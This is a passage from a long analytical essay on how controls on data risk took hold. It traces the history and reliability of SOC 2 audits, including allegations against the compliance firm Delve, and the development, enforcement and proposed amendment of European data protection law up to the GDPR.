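A breach notification law requires a company to act only after it has lost someone's records. Companies that give records to suppliers want some assurance beforehand, and American companies have mostly obtained it through contracts. They send suppliers security questionnaires, and many also ask for an independent accountant's report, usually a SOC 2, which no general statute requires. The history of SOC 2 shows how long a control can take to establish when the pressure comes from customers.

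Customers need these reports because they bear a risk they can't see. For example, Capital One, an American bank, keeps account balances on computers run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* (Schoenfeld, 2020) uses this case to explain the demand for the reports. If data leaks from those computers, Capital One has to answer to its depositors and, under breach laws such as California's, notify them.

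Asking a supplier questions takes little effort, but a supplier that wants the contract has a reason to give reassuring answers. Inspecting its systems would be more reliable, but Schoenfeld points out that Amazon couldn't let every customer do this without considerable disruption. Amazon instead hires the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine its systems and shows customers the report. This saves everyone work, but the company being examined chooses and pays its examiner.

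### How a questionnaire and a SOC 2 examination work

Two-factor authentication requires users to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a code from a phone. A customer might want to know whether a supplier requires it for staff who connect to its network from home.

The customer sends the supplier a security questionnaire, a spreadsheet of questions about topics such as access, encryption, backups and staff training. One widely used version is the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit coalition of cloud companies and their advisers. Its questions are mostly yes-or-no, and each corresponds to an item in the Alliance's catalogue of safeguards. An employee of the supplier fills in the answers, sometimes with comments. The customer reads the answers, follows up on any that are worrying, and then either asks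 for changes to the contract or accepts the risk. Usually nobody checks whether the answers are true, and a "yes" to the question about two-factor authentication may be true of one system and false of another.

A SOC 2 examination begins with the supplier's managers deciding what it will cover, which can be the whole company, a subsidiary, a business function or a single system. They also choose which of five sets of criteria to apply:

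- security
- availability, meaning that the system works when customers need it
- processing integrity, meaning that it handles data completely and correctly
- confidentiality
- privacy

The managers describe the system and list the controls that they believe satisfy the criteria. Amazon's managers, for example, listed 92 controls for an examination of its cloud business. The accountant then gives an opinion on the managers' statements. In a Type I report, the opinion covers whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed as of a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period. A supplier that switched on two-factor authentication the day before the date of a Type I examination could pass on that point, but a Type II examination should show whether staff had been using it for months.

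Schoenfeld read the reports he could obtain and described how auditors tested particular controls. One auditor checked two-factor authentication by interviewing the system managers and then inspecting the network's settings to confirm that remote users needed it. For a related control, the same auditor watched an engineer try to log in to a machine without permission, and also tested a large sample of logins. Another auditor checked who could use a company's encryption keys by taking a sample of the employees responsible for the keys and comparing their actual access with company policy. The reports list such tests and their results, whereas the published report on a financial audit generally gives only the auditor's opinion.

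The accountant must be a certified public accountant (CPA) licensed by a state. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards for these examinations. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains that a SOC 2 gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. But she objects to calling it a certification, because two companies with SOC 2 reports may have had quite different things examined.

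A SOC 2 report is meant only for readers who know enough about the supplier's system to understand it, such as customers, regulators and business partners. A supplier that wants a report it can publish can buy a SOC 3 report, which covers the same subject but leaves out the detail. Restricting access to SOC 2 reports protects sensitive information about the supplier's defences, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to compare reports and notice bad ones. Even Schoenfeld could not obtain some reports, because the companies would show them only to customers.

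### Why buyers agreed on standard questions

In 2001, American bank regulators published guidance on the risks of relying on outside companies. They expected a bank to investigate a supplier before signing a contract, include safeguards in it, and keep checking afterwards. Guidance does not have the force of a statute, but examiners can criticize a bank for ignoring it. Banks therefore had a strong reason to question their suppliers, and a supplier that wanted their business had to answer. Through the banks, the regulators put pressure on companies they mostly did not supervise.

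Each bank could write its own questions, which multiplied the work for suppliers. If 100 banks each question the same 50 suppliers, the suppliers have to complete 5,000 questionnaires. With one shared form, they can prepare just 50 sets of answers, one per supplier. In the mid-2000s, a banking industry programme called Shared Assessments introduced such a form, the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, or SIG. The security executive Lenny Zeltser quotes the programme's explanation that the SIG gave suppliers "a repeatable response to proprietary questionnaires from clients". Buyers also saved time because they could use the SIG as their default questionnaire.

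Other groups of buyers later made their own forms. The Cloud Security Alliance produced the CAIQ in about 2010, as companies moved more of their data to cloud providers. American universities followed in 2016 with the Higher Education Cloud Vendor Assessment Tool (HECVAT), 15 years after the bank guidance and about a decade after the SIG. Much like the banks, many campuses had been separately questioning the same suppliers. Banks probably moved first because their regulators were pushing them.

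The table puts the questionnaires and the audits in order.

| Date | Control | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | SAS 70 audit standard | Checking suppliers whose work affects a customer's accounts |
| Late 1990s | WebTrust and SysTrust | Attestation of online businesses and computer systems |
| 2001 | Bank guidance on third parties | Making banks manage the risks of outsourcing |
| Mid-2000s | SIG | Replacing banks' separate questionnaires |
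| April 2010 | SSAE 16 | Replacing SAS 70 for financial reporting |
| About 2010 | CAIQ | Questioning cloud providers |
| May 2011 | SOC 2 guide | Attestation of suppliers' security and related controls |
| 2016 | HECVAT | Questioning suppliers to universities |

Accountants were offering attestations about computer systems several years before the banks had a shared questionnaire, which doesn't fit the expectation that weaker controls arrive first. But long before either existed, individual customers were almost certainly asking their suppliers how they protected data, and nobody recorded when this started.

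### How an accounting standard became a security badge

Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70) was an odd choice for checking security, because accountants had designed it to solve a problem with financial audits. When a company pays an outside firm to run its payroll, the firm's mistakes can end up in the company's accounts. The company's auditor needs to know that the payroll firm's controls work, but can't feasibly examine them on site. Under SAS 70, the payroll firm hired its own auditor to examine its controls, and the auditors of all its customers could rely on the report.

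According to *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011), by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit computer systems, data centres, cloud companies and other suppliers then found that potential customers were worried mainly about security. The suppliers could show them a SAS 70 report. Companies began using the reports for all sorts of assurance, including whether a hospital's outside pharmacy protected patients' privacy. Many large companies posted their reports online as a "seal of approval".

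SAS 70 explicitly covered only controls over financial reporting. It had no fixed list of controls, so the supplier's managers decided what the auditor would examine and could leave out something important. Zeltser quotes the research firm Gartner, which called presenting SAS 70 as a security certification "a deceptive and harmful practice". A Gartner analyst said a SAS 70 Type II report proved only that the supplier was performing the controls it had paid the auditor to evaluate.

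Better-suited standards already existed. In the late 1990s, the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart had introduced SysTrust, which had defined criteria for examining whether a computer system was reliable. Accountants could also report on non-financial controls under the AICPA's general attestation standard. Accounting Today's *AICPA Offers Guidance on Next Generation of SAS 70* notes that companies had misused SAS 70 even though the correct standard was in place.

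Suppliers used SAS 70 reports to answer security questions partly because the standard was familiar. Accounting Today refers to its "great deal of brand recognition". Many suppliers already needed a report for their customers' auditors, so reusing it cost them little. They probably also liked being free to choose their own controls. Customers often trusted a report because it existed, without checking what the auditor had covered.

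The AICPA then separated the two uses. In April 2010, it issued a standard, SSAE 16, for controls that affect financial reporting. Reports under this standard became known as SOC 1. In May 2011, it published a guide to SOC 2 reports, which cover security and the four other subjects listed above. "SOC" originally stood for "Service Organization Control" and now stands for "System and Organization Controls".

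SOC 2 combined ideas that accountants already had. Its criteria came from the Trust Services principles, the same family that SysTrust used, and its reports described the auditor's tests in detail, much as SAS 70 reports did. The Cloud Security Alliance thought the resemblance to SAS 70 would help the market accept SOC 2, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Cloud Security Alliance endorses AICPA SOC report* (2013). So for most of the decade or more between SysTrust and SOC 2, accountants already knew how to examine a computer system, but had not yet offered the examination in a form that suppliers wanted to buy and customers recognized.

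### Two ways to count the lag

The length of the lag depends on the start date and on whether SAS 70 counts as a control on this risk. Companies were sending records to outside processors long before cloud computing, and payroll bureaus were running other companies' payrolls on computers by the early 1960s. The first widely reported harm is harder to choose, but June 2005 is a reasonable candidate. That month, MasterCard disclosed that an intruder at CardSystems Solutions, a payment processor, had exposed up to 40 million card accounts. Smaller cases had occurred earlier.

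| Count from | To SAS 70, 1992 | To SysTrust, late 1990s | To the SOC 2 guide, May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computerized payroll bureaus, early 1960s | about 30 years | more than 35 years | about 50 years |
| CardSystems breach, June 2005 | −13 years | about −6 years | 5.9 years |

The control came 13 years before the widely reported harm if any independent examination of a supplier counts, but six years after it if only SOC 2 counts. Excluding SAS 70 makes more sense, because an auditor could follow that standard properly without ever looking at the controls that keep intruders out. SysTrust is a harder case because it was a suitable control, but few buyers seem to have insisted on it, so using its publication date makes the market look more prepared than it was.

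The same difficulty is likely to arise whenever a new risk resembles an old one. People extend a familiar control to cover the new risk, and for a while it is unclear whether a control exists. If forecasters count only a purpose-built standard as control, they may miss years of partial protection, but if they also count the borrowed standard, they may include protection that customers never had.

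### How many suppliers have a SOC report

The AICPA has surveyed accounting firms about their SOC work, but the results measure growth in that work rather than the share of suppliers that have a report. AICPA's *SOC survey results point to the value of SOC 1 and 2 engagements* (2023) links growth of almost 50 per cent to greater awareness of IT security at suppliers. The AICPA surveyed firms again in 2023. It received answers from more than 400, with revenues ranging from under $5 million to over $1 billion, and concluded that the market was still expanding (AICPA's *Discover the latest trends in SOC Reporting* (2024)). A growing number of reports could still cover only a minority of suppliers, so establishing majority coverage would require a survey that asks suppliers whether they have one.

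Schoenfeld searched for SOC reports from 2018 onwards for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed American companies, as it stood in mid-2019. He found reports on the websites of about 12 per cent of them. He asked the investor relations departments of the others whether the company had had a SOC audit, and all of them answered. He also asked some of the companies whose reports he had already found, and all of them confirmed that they had had one.

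In total, 146 companies, or 29 per cent, had a SOC report. The share varied greatly between industries.

| Industry | Share with a SOC report |
|---|---|
| Information technology | 62% |
| Communication services | 48% |
| Financials | 48% |
| Health care | 30% |
| Energy | 11% |
| Utilities | 11% |
| Materials | 8% |

This is roughly what we would expect if customers' worries about their data create the demand for SOC reports. A mining company holds little of its customers' data, so few customers would ask it for a report. Companies whose annual reports used terms such as "database" and "cloud platform" more often were also more likely to have a SOC report, even after Schoenfeld controlled for industry. The difference was largest for internet services and infrastructure, where a company was about 72 percentage points more likely to have a SOC report than otherwise expected.

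The 29 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of whether SOC reports had reached the companies that needed them. The 62 per cent figure for information technology is more relevant, and suggests that most large technology companies had some kind of SOC report by about 2019, eight years after the SOC 2 guide. Coverage could have reached a majority much sooner, because Schoenfeld studied only one point in time and many of these companies may have switched from SAS 70 straight away.

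On the other hand, the figure overstates SOC 2 coverage. Many companies would not tell Schoenfeld whether they had a SOC 1 or a SOC 2 report, so he counted the two together. He also counted a company as covered even if the auditor had examined only one product. And the S&P 500 leaves out small suppliers, which may hold just as much sensitive data and have less money to protect it.

After controlling for size, industry and other factors, Schoenfeld estimated that large companies with SOC reports paid about $900,000 a year more in audit-related fees than those without, enough for 3,000 hours of work at a typical rate of $300 an hour. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid $6.2 million for its SOC audits in 2018. No general law required these audits, so the spending suggests that companies expected to lose business without them. However, Schoenfeld didn't study whether the audits prevented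 breaches, and the evidence that they reduce harm is even weaker than the evidence for breach notification laws.

### When SOC 2 became expected

SOC 2 reports were at first optional for suppliers, but at some point many customers began to demand them. The earliest sign of this change is from February 2013, when the Cloud Security Alliance endorsed SOC 2 Type II reports as likely to satisfy most users of most cloud providers if the auditor also applied the Alliance's own criteria. The endorsement was not entirely independent, because the Alliance's members included Ernst & Young, Deloitte and PwC, which sell these examinations, and it had worked closely with the AICPA on its position paper.

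By 2026, customers widely expected suppliers to have SOC 2 audits. Pawlicki called SOC 2 a "market imperative" for suppliers that want to reassure customers about their data. A critic of the industry, whose allegations are discussed below, wrote that practically all technology companies selling to large businesses needed a SOC 2 audit from the past year.

Those two dates are 13 years apart, and no source narrows the gap much. Schoenfeld's figures suggest that SOC reports were already normal among large technology companies by 2019, but a company may buy a report because some customers want one, long before most insist on it. Finding the date when most did would require an annual survey of what buyers demanded from suppliers. Without one, the lag between the SOC 2 guide and most buyers expecting a report could be from two to almost fifteen years, though it was probably under eight for large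 technology suppliers.

### Whether the reports are reliable

The growth of SOC 2 attracted software companies that help suppliers prepare for an examination. Their tools can connect to a supplier's systems and collect evidence automatically, so the supplier doesn't have to send the accountant screenshots. By early 2026, there were dozens of these companies, and some promised results within weeks or even hours, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Most are not accounting firms and can't sign the reports, so some refer clients to accountants in their own networks.

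Members of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group told the magazine that this was pressuring accountants to cut corners. One of them, Terry O'Brien, described firms whose reports were identical except for the client's logo. The AICPA's members have a commercial reason to criticize cheap competitors, and the software companies reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. But the AICPA directed much of its criticism at accountants. Pawlicki said the biggest problem was software companies drafting standard reports for CPAs who signed them without doing any of the work.

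Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists terms in contracts between software companies and accountants that could threaten an accountant's independence. For example, the software company may set the examination fee or a fixed deadline, forbid the accountant to criticize it, or charge the accountant for access to evidence. An accountant who gets most of their clients from one software company would also find it hard to fail many of them.

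In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused one of these companies, Delve, of fraud. Two MIT dropouts had founded Delve in 2023, and investors had valued it at $300 million. It sold software that it said could make companies compliant in days. The writer, who worked for one of Delve's clients and had compared notes with people at several others, claimed that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that accounting firms approved them without independent checks (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

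According to DeepDelver, Delve's software supplied minutes for board meetings that never happened, a ready-made list of ten risks, and accounts of security exercises that nobody had carried out. The client only had to accept them. The software also produced a public web page describing the client's security before the client had done any work. The page for DeepDelver's company listed data recovery exercises and a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system, but the company had done neither.

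Delve first asked DeepDelver's company for $15,000, and the company ended up paying $6,000. At the hourly rate Schoenfeld assumed, $6,000 would pay for 20 hours of an accountant's time, and the price also included the software, a second certification and a penetration test. A small company needs far less auditing than Amazon does, but it is hard to see how $6,000 could pay for careful work.

The main evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet that led to hundreds of clients' reports. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the cybersecurity research firm IANS, summarizes the analysis, which found nearly identical standard text in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type II reports stated the auditor's conclusions in identical words, including a sentence with a missing word. DeepDelver also alleged that some conclusions had been written before the period under examination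 ended.

Delve denied the allegations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that it didn't issue reports, that licensed auditors tested the controls independently, and that clients could choose their own auditor. It argued that companies following the same standards would naturally use similar wording, and that its board minutes and policies were templates for clients to edit.

This is a reasonable explanation for some of the shared text, since auditors' opinions follow standard forms. An auditor could also draft a conclusion first and correct it after testing. Still, it would be surprising if independent tests at 259 companies had all led to conclusions in the same words. Delve itself says a draft report comes before the auditors test the controls, which is at least consistent with part of the accusation. The text of the reports can't show whether anyone did the tests. The auditors'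 working papers should show this, but they are not public.

Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later apologized to customers and admitted that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he announced free repeat audits, the removal of some accounting firms from Delve's network, and a halt to any automation that touched the audit process. He also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences to steal its data. That would be serious if true, but it wouldn't make the reports more reliable.

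The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory by April. Several clients said they were moving to competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. The AICPA posted a notice that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance company it did not name. The notice contains no findings, and the central allegation remains unproven.

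Even if Delve is right about its auditors, DeepDelver's account shows a weakness on the customer's side. The writer's company knew that Delve's standard policies described safeguards the company didn't have, but adopted them anyway because it had no time to rewrite them. It needed a report to sell to larger businesses, and those sales depended on the buyers receiving a report rather than reading it closely. SAS 70 had the same problem, so replacing it with a more suitable standard did not by itself make buyers more careful.

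The AICPA responded quickly. It already required accounting firms to have their work inspected by other accountants, in what are called peer reviews. In May 2026, it issued new advice to those reviewers, described in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Checking one SOC 2 examination is often not enough, because a standard report can seem good until someone compares it with another. Where reviewers see warning signs, such as unrealistically short timetables, they may now select about five examinations and compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical, the work doesn't meet professional standards. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact reviewers early in each review of a firm that does SOC 2 work.

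That was less than three months after the allegations against Delve, although the AICPA had been warning about quick reports since February. It could act this fast because it already had reviewers and the authority to direct them, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission did after the flash crash. Peer review can't catch everyone, because some accountants have not enrolled in it and some people may be signing reports without a licence. In its notice, the AICPA promises to act against members who break the rules, including those who have not enrolled, and to refer unlicensed firms and practitioners to state boards of accountancy.

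## European data protection law and the GDPR

European countries created public authorities for personal data early on, whereas American companies mostly check their suppliers through contracts. Data protection law sets rules for how organizations collect, keep and share information about people, and has an independent official supervise those organizations. A German state had a weak version of this in 1970, 22 years before the SAS 70 audit standard and 32 years before California's breach law, even though supervision is the most compulsory kind of control.

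The strongest version of European data protection law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Depending on the start date used, European data protection controls arrived either within a decade or after more than twenty years.

### From Hesse to the GDPR

| Date | Instrument | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 1970 | Hesse's Data Protection Act | Public bodies in one German state |
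| 11 May 1973 | Sweden's Data Act | Anyone keeping computerized files on people |
| 23 September 1980 | OECD privacy guidelines | Nobody, since they were a recommendation |
| 28 January 1981 | Convention 108 of the Council of Europe | Countries that ratified it, from 1 October 1985 |
| 24 October 1995 | Directive 95/46/EC | EU member states, which had three years to pass national laws |
| 27 April 2016 | GDPR | Organizations directly, from 25 May 2018 |

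Hesse's government wanted to use computers for planning. According to *National Data Protection Laws before 1980* (2019), the state began collecting data on a large scale after a 1965 development plan, hoping to base policy on facts rather than intuition. Critics feared that computers would give the government an advantage over parliament and leave citizens with no privacy. Parliament authorized a network of data centres on 16 December 1969, and the government introduced a data protection bill on 25 June 1970. The Act took effect on 13 October, according to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Gratulation nach Hessen* (2020), a press release from the neighbouring state's data protection authority. The law was therefore in force less than ten months after parliament authorized the data centres.

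The government said it was acting to prevent harmful effects, so it probably acted before the first widely reported harm, which would make the lag negative. One large public protest came more than a decade later, against a German census with more than 150 questions. Officials also planned to use the answers to update local registers of residents (IAPP, *Privacy Law and History*, 2013).

The early law was weak, however. It created a commissioner, first elected by parliament in June 1971, who could only demand information and recommend changes. Some legal scholars doubted that this would work. In the office's first annual report, Hessischer Datenschutzbeauftragter's *Erster Tätigkeitsbericht* (1972), the commissioner replied that ministries had so far taken the recommendations seriously. This was limited evidence, since it covered only ten months. The report also explains that lawmakers knowingly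 passed an early law that would need additions rather than wait for a perfect one. Hesse's present statute is its fifth data protection law, according to the state's data protection authority, HBDI (2023).

The Hessian commissioner also rejected the common advice to wait until computer systems had developed further. Once the state had paid for the machines and reorganized its offices around them, adding safeguards would be expensive or even impossible. This is essentially the dilemma that Collingridge published eight years later. To avoid it, Hesse legislated while the systems were still being planned.

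Hesse couldn't regulate private companies effectively, because federal law took precedence and companies could move their data processing elsewhere. Germany passed a federal law covering them in 1977. Sweden's 1973 law already covered private organizations, and required a licence from a new inspectorate for computerized files on people. *The Data Act 1973* (Data Inspection Board of Sweden, 1996), an English translation of the amended Act, defines such a file broadly enough to include a simple computerized list. France passed its data protection law on 6 January 1978.

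The OECD's voluntary international guidelines came ten years after the first binding law. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, wrote them partly to stop differences between existing national laws from obstructing the flow of data. The 1995 Directive had a similar aim within the EU.

A directive instructs member states to pass laws, so its adoption date is a poor guide to when it affects anyone. Sweden's government introduced its bill in December 1997 (Regeringen, *Personuppgiftslag*, 1997), and the new law took effect on 24 October 1998, the day of the deadline. France finished implementing the directive in August 2004, almost six years late. The GDPR avoided this problem because it is a regulation, which is "directly applicable in all Member States" (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016).

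### Why there are two defensible lags

General Electric's Integrated Data Store, often described as the first database management system, came into use around 1964. The web became commercial about thirty years later, and the first banner advertisements appeared in October 1994, a convenient start date for the business of collecting data about people online.

| Count from | To Hesse's Act | To Sweden's Act | To the 1995 Directive | To the GDPR's adoption | To its application |
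|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer databases, about 1964 | 6 to 7 years | 9 years | 31 years | 52 years | 54 years |
| Web advertising, October 1994 | −24 years | −21 years | 1 year | 21.5 years | 23.6 years |

The first binding rule, Hesse's Act, came six or seven years after computer databases, and the first national rule came nine years after them. Hesse's Act came 19 years after the first commercial computers, which date from 1951. The GDPR came more than twenty years after web advertising began. All these figures are correct, but the GDPR figure measures the wait for stronger control, while the others measure the wait for any control at all.

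Data protection laws already applied to companies in Sweden, France and Germany when the web arrived. The GDPR replaced the 1995 Directive but kept many of its principles. It is therefore not an example of a new risk that went uncontrolled for twenty years.

The older laws were also weaker than the GDPR. In January 2014, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Google €150,000 for breaking French data protection law, which was the most it could impose and far too little to affect Google's behavior. Under the GDPR, authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For forecasting, the laws in Hesse and Sweden belong with other first controls, and the GDPR belongs with cases in which a government strengthened an existing control.

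### How long each stage of the GDPR took

EU legislation starts with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each work out a position on it. Negotiators from all three institutions then negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must both adopt it. The law usually allows a transition period before its duties apply.

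| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to Parliament's position | 25 January 2012 to 12 March 2014 | 25.5 |
| Parliament's position to the Council's | 12 March 2014 to 15 June 2015 | 15 |
| Council's position to political agreement | 15 June to 15 December 2015 | 6 |
| Agreement to signature | 15 December 2015 to 27 April 2016 | 4.5 |
| Signature to application | 27 April 2016 to 25 May 2018 | 25 |

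The whole process took 76 months. The Council worked on the proposal in parallel with Parliament and took 41 months to reach its position. Negotiations between the institutions took only six months. About a third of the total was a transition period that lawmakers chose in advance. The law entered into force on 24 May 2016, twenty days after its publication, but nobody had to comply with it for the next two years.

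The typical American state took four months from filing a breach bill to signing it, while the EU took 51 months from proposing the GDPR to signing it. Much of the difference comes from what the laws cover. A breach law imposes a single duty, whereas the GDPR covers the reasons for which organizations may use data, people's rights to see or delete it, transfers abroad, and cooperation between national authorities. Members of the European Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments. The earlier Directive also took about five years from proposal to adoption, and the deadline for national laws was three years after that.

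An EU proposal therefore gives much longer notice than an American state bill. The Commission had also opened a public consultation in July 2009, two and a half years before it proposed the GDPR.

### The effect of the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents described, among other things, how the agency obtained data from American internet companies. The GDPR proposal was already 16 months old, so the disclosures cannot have prompted it. As with California's breach law, the focusing event came when a bill was already in progress.

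It seems to have affected the bill's contents. In October 2013, Parliament's civil liberties committee voted to raise the maximum fine from the Commission's proposed 2 per cent of turnover to 5 per cent. The committee also restored a clause restricting the transfer of data to foreign authorities, which the Commission had removed from an earlier draft. The final law has a 4 per cent maximum and a weaker version of the clause.

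The political scientist Agustín Rossi (2018) goes further in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, arguing that business lobbying was on course to weaken the proposal seriously until the disclosures made privacy a prominent public issue. This is plausible, although we can't know what the Council would have agreed to without Snowden. There is less reason to think the disclosures made the process fast, since the Council still took two more years to reach its position.

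### Compliance and enforcement

The GDPR legally covered every relevant organization from the first day, so majority coverage was immediate, but actual compliance took longer. In a Ponemon Institute survey for the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, published in April 2018, 52 per cent of companies expected to comply by the deadline. Shortly after the deadline, TrustArc, which sells compliance software, surveyed 600 professionals in the United States, Britain and the rest of the EU. Only 20 per cent said their companies were compliant, though 74 per cent expected them to be by the end of the year. The two surveys used different samples, and both sponsors benefit when companies worry about compliance. Still, many companies apparently needed more than the two-year transition period to comply.

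Many regulators were not ready either. When Reuters surveyed national and regional authorities in early May 2018, 17 of the 24 that replied said they lacked the funding or would initially lack the powers to do their new job.

The first large fine nevertheless came only eight months after the GDPR began to apply. On 21 January 2019, the CNIL fined Google €50 million, 333 times its 2014 fine, for failing to inform users properly or obtain valid consent for personalized advertising. Two campaign groups, noyb and La Quadrature du Net, had complained about Google within days of the law taking effect.

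France could act alone because the CNIL concluded that Google did not yet have a main European establishment that made the relevant decisions. Most large cases since then have gone through a single lead authority, in the country of the company's main establishment, which consults the other authorities. *General data protection regulation (GDPR)*, the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex, calls this the one-stop shop. For many American technology companies, the lead authority is Ireland's.

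In May 2023, Ireland also imposed the largest fine up to the end of 2025, €1.2 billion against Facebook's parent company, Meta, for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The Irish authority had not planned a fine, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, instructed it to impose one. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who later founded noyb, had first complained about Facebook's transfers in June 2013, relying on Snowden's disclosures. In October 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a news page of the German site netzpolitik.org, reported a "record" fine for a Microsoft subsidiary over data from the dating app Grindr, though it may be a record in only one country.

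Cross-border cases have accumulated. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that Ireland had yet to resolve 98 per cent of 164 major cases. The Irish authority disputed the council's counting method. The Commission's July 2024 evaluation gives a less alarming picture for the EU as a whole. By November 2023, authorities had registered about 2,400 cases in their shared system, and lead authorities had issued around 1,500 draft decisions. Some complaints end in a settlement, so the gap is not all backlog, but it is large for a law that was then more than five years old.

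Regulation 2025/2518 is supposed to speed these cases up. It standardizes how authorities handle complaints and share information, and it generally gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complicated cases. The Commission proposed it in July 2023, and Parliament and the Council signed it 29 months later, in November 2025. It will not apply until April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR began to apply, which is longer than the whole process of making the GDPR took.

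### What the GDPR did to firms

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of how apps enter the market and how people choose between them, they calculate that consumers eventually lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps. Because developers sell the same apps worldwide, the study has no clearly unaffected group for comparison, and other changes in 2018, including changes to the store itself, could account for part of the fall. The calculation of consumers' losses also leaves out the value of the privacy they gained.

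Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied websites instead, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). Many websites load software from outside suppliers to show advertisements or measure visits, and this software often tracks visitors. The researchers recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after May 2018. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small ones, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. By the end of 2018, websites were using as many suppliers overall as before the GDPR, but the effects persisted for advertising suppliers, which regulators examined most closely. One plausible explanation for the rebound is that website owners expected strict enforcement in May but no longer expected it by December.

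*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, is probably the most convincing of these studies because it has a comparison group. The researchers used seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider to compare changes at EU firms with those at similar American firms. Relative to the American firms, the EU firms reduced their data storage by 26 per cent and their data processing by 15 per cent. The researchers estimate that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20 per cent increase in the cost of data. Some firms may have moved data to other providers or their own machines, which would make the true reduction smaller.

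The GDPR changed what firms did, and it probably had a larger effect than the American breach notification laws. It is harder to say whether people are better off. Storing less data should leave less to steal or misuse, but none of the three studies measures harm to the people the data describes.

### The proposal to amend the GDPR

In November 2025, seven and a half years after the GDPR took effect, the Commission proposed relaxing parts of it. The changes are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also amend other digital laws, including the EU AI Act. The Commission said the package would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

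The most contentious change concerned the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's version, information would not count as personal data for one organization merely because someone else could identify the person it describes. This narrower definition would take some data outside the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities objected. The national governments also objected, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and the Council kept the existing definition in the position it announced on 21 October 2026.

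The Council accepted looser rules elsewhere. Its position includes provisions on using personal data, including sensitive data, to train AI models, subject to safeguards. It would also let websites place some cookies, the small files that identify a browser, without asking for consent, for example to measure their audience. The Council of the EU's announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026), presents all this as simplification. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) quotes ministers promising to maintain "high standards for data privacy".

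The Commission also proposes to require organizations to tell their regulator only about high-risk breaches, and to give them 96 hours to do so. They must currently report a breach within 72 hours, normally unless it is unlikely to pose a risk to people. Kesari's American results give some support to both the current rule and the proposed change, because notifying a regulator and excluding low-risk breaches were each associated with less identity theft.

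noyb's *Ranking* (2026) argues that lobbyists have captured the process and that the changes mostly benefit large technology and AI companies. A study by the European Trade Union Institute, which *Digitaler Omnibus* summarizes, concludes that employees would lose some of their data rights, and the Commission made the proposal without a full assessment of its effects. Industry has the opposite complaint, that the revision is too slow, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*.

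The Council reached a position on the Commission's amendments in 11 months, compared with 41 for the GDPR. It had less to settle because it was amending an existing law. Parliament is now holding up the process, since trilogues can't begin until it has a position. *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from Sweden's main business lobby, Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules by October, and that by early December a split within the largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, had interrupted their talks. If Parliament agreed on a position in January 2027, and the remaining stages took as long as they did for the GDPR, the Commission's amendments would become law in about November 2027, two years after they were proposed.

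## Controls on cloud computing

The GDPR covers personal data wherever an organization keeps it, including on someone else's computers. Cloud computing means renting those computers, or software that runs on them, over the internet. Companies had long sent payroll records to outside bureaus, but Amazon made renting computers far easier. On 14 March 2006, it opened a storage service called S3 to any developer, as Amazon Web Services' *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage* (2006) announced.

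Counting from that date, the first voluntary security guidance for the cloud took about three years, and an American government approval programme took under six. European financial regulators took almost twenty years to supervise any cloud provider directly. The gap is wide partly because these controls address different risks.

### Three risks in the cloud

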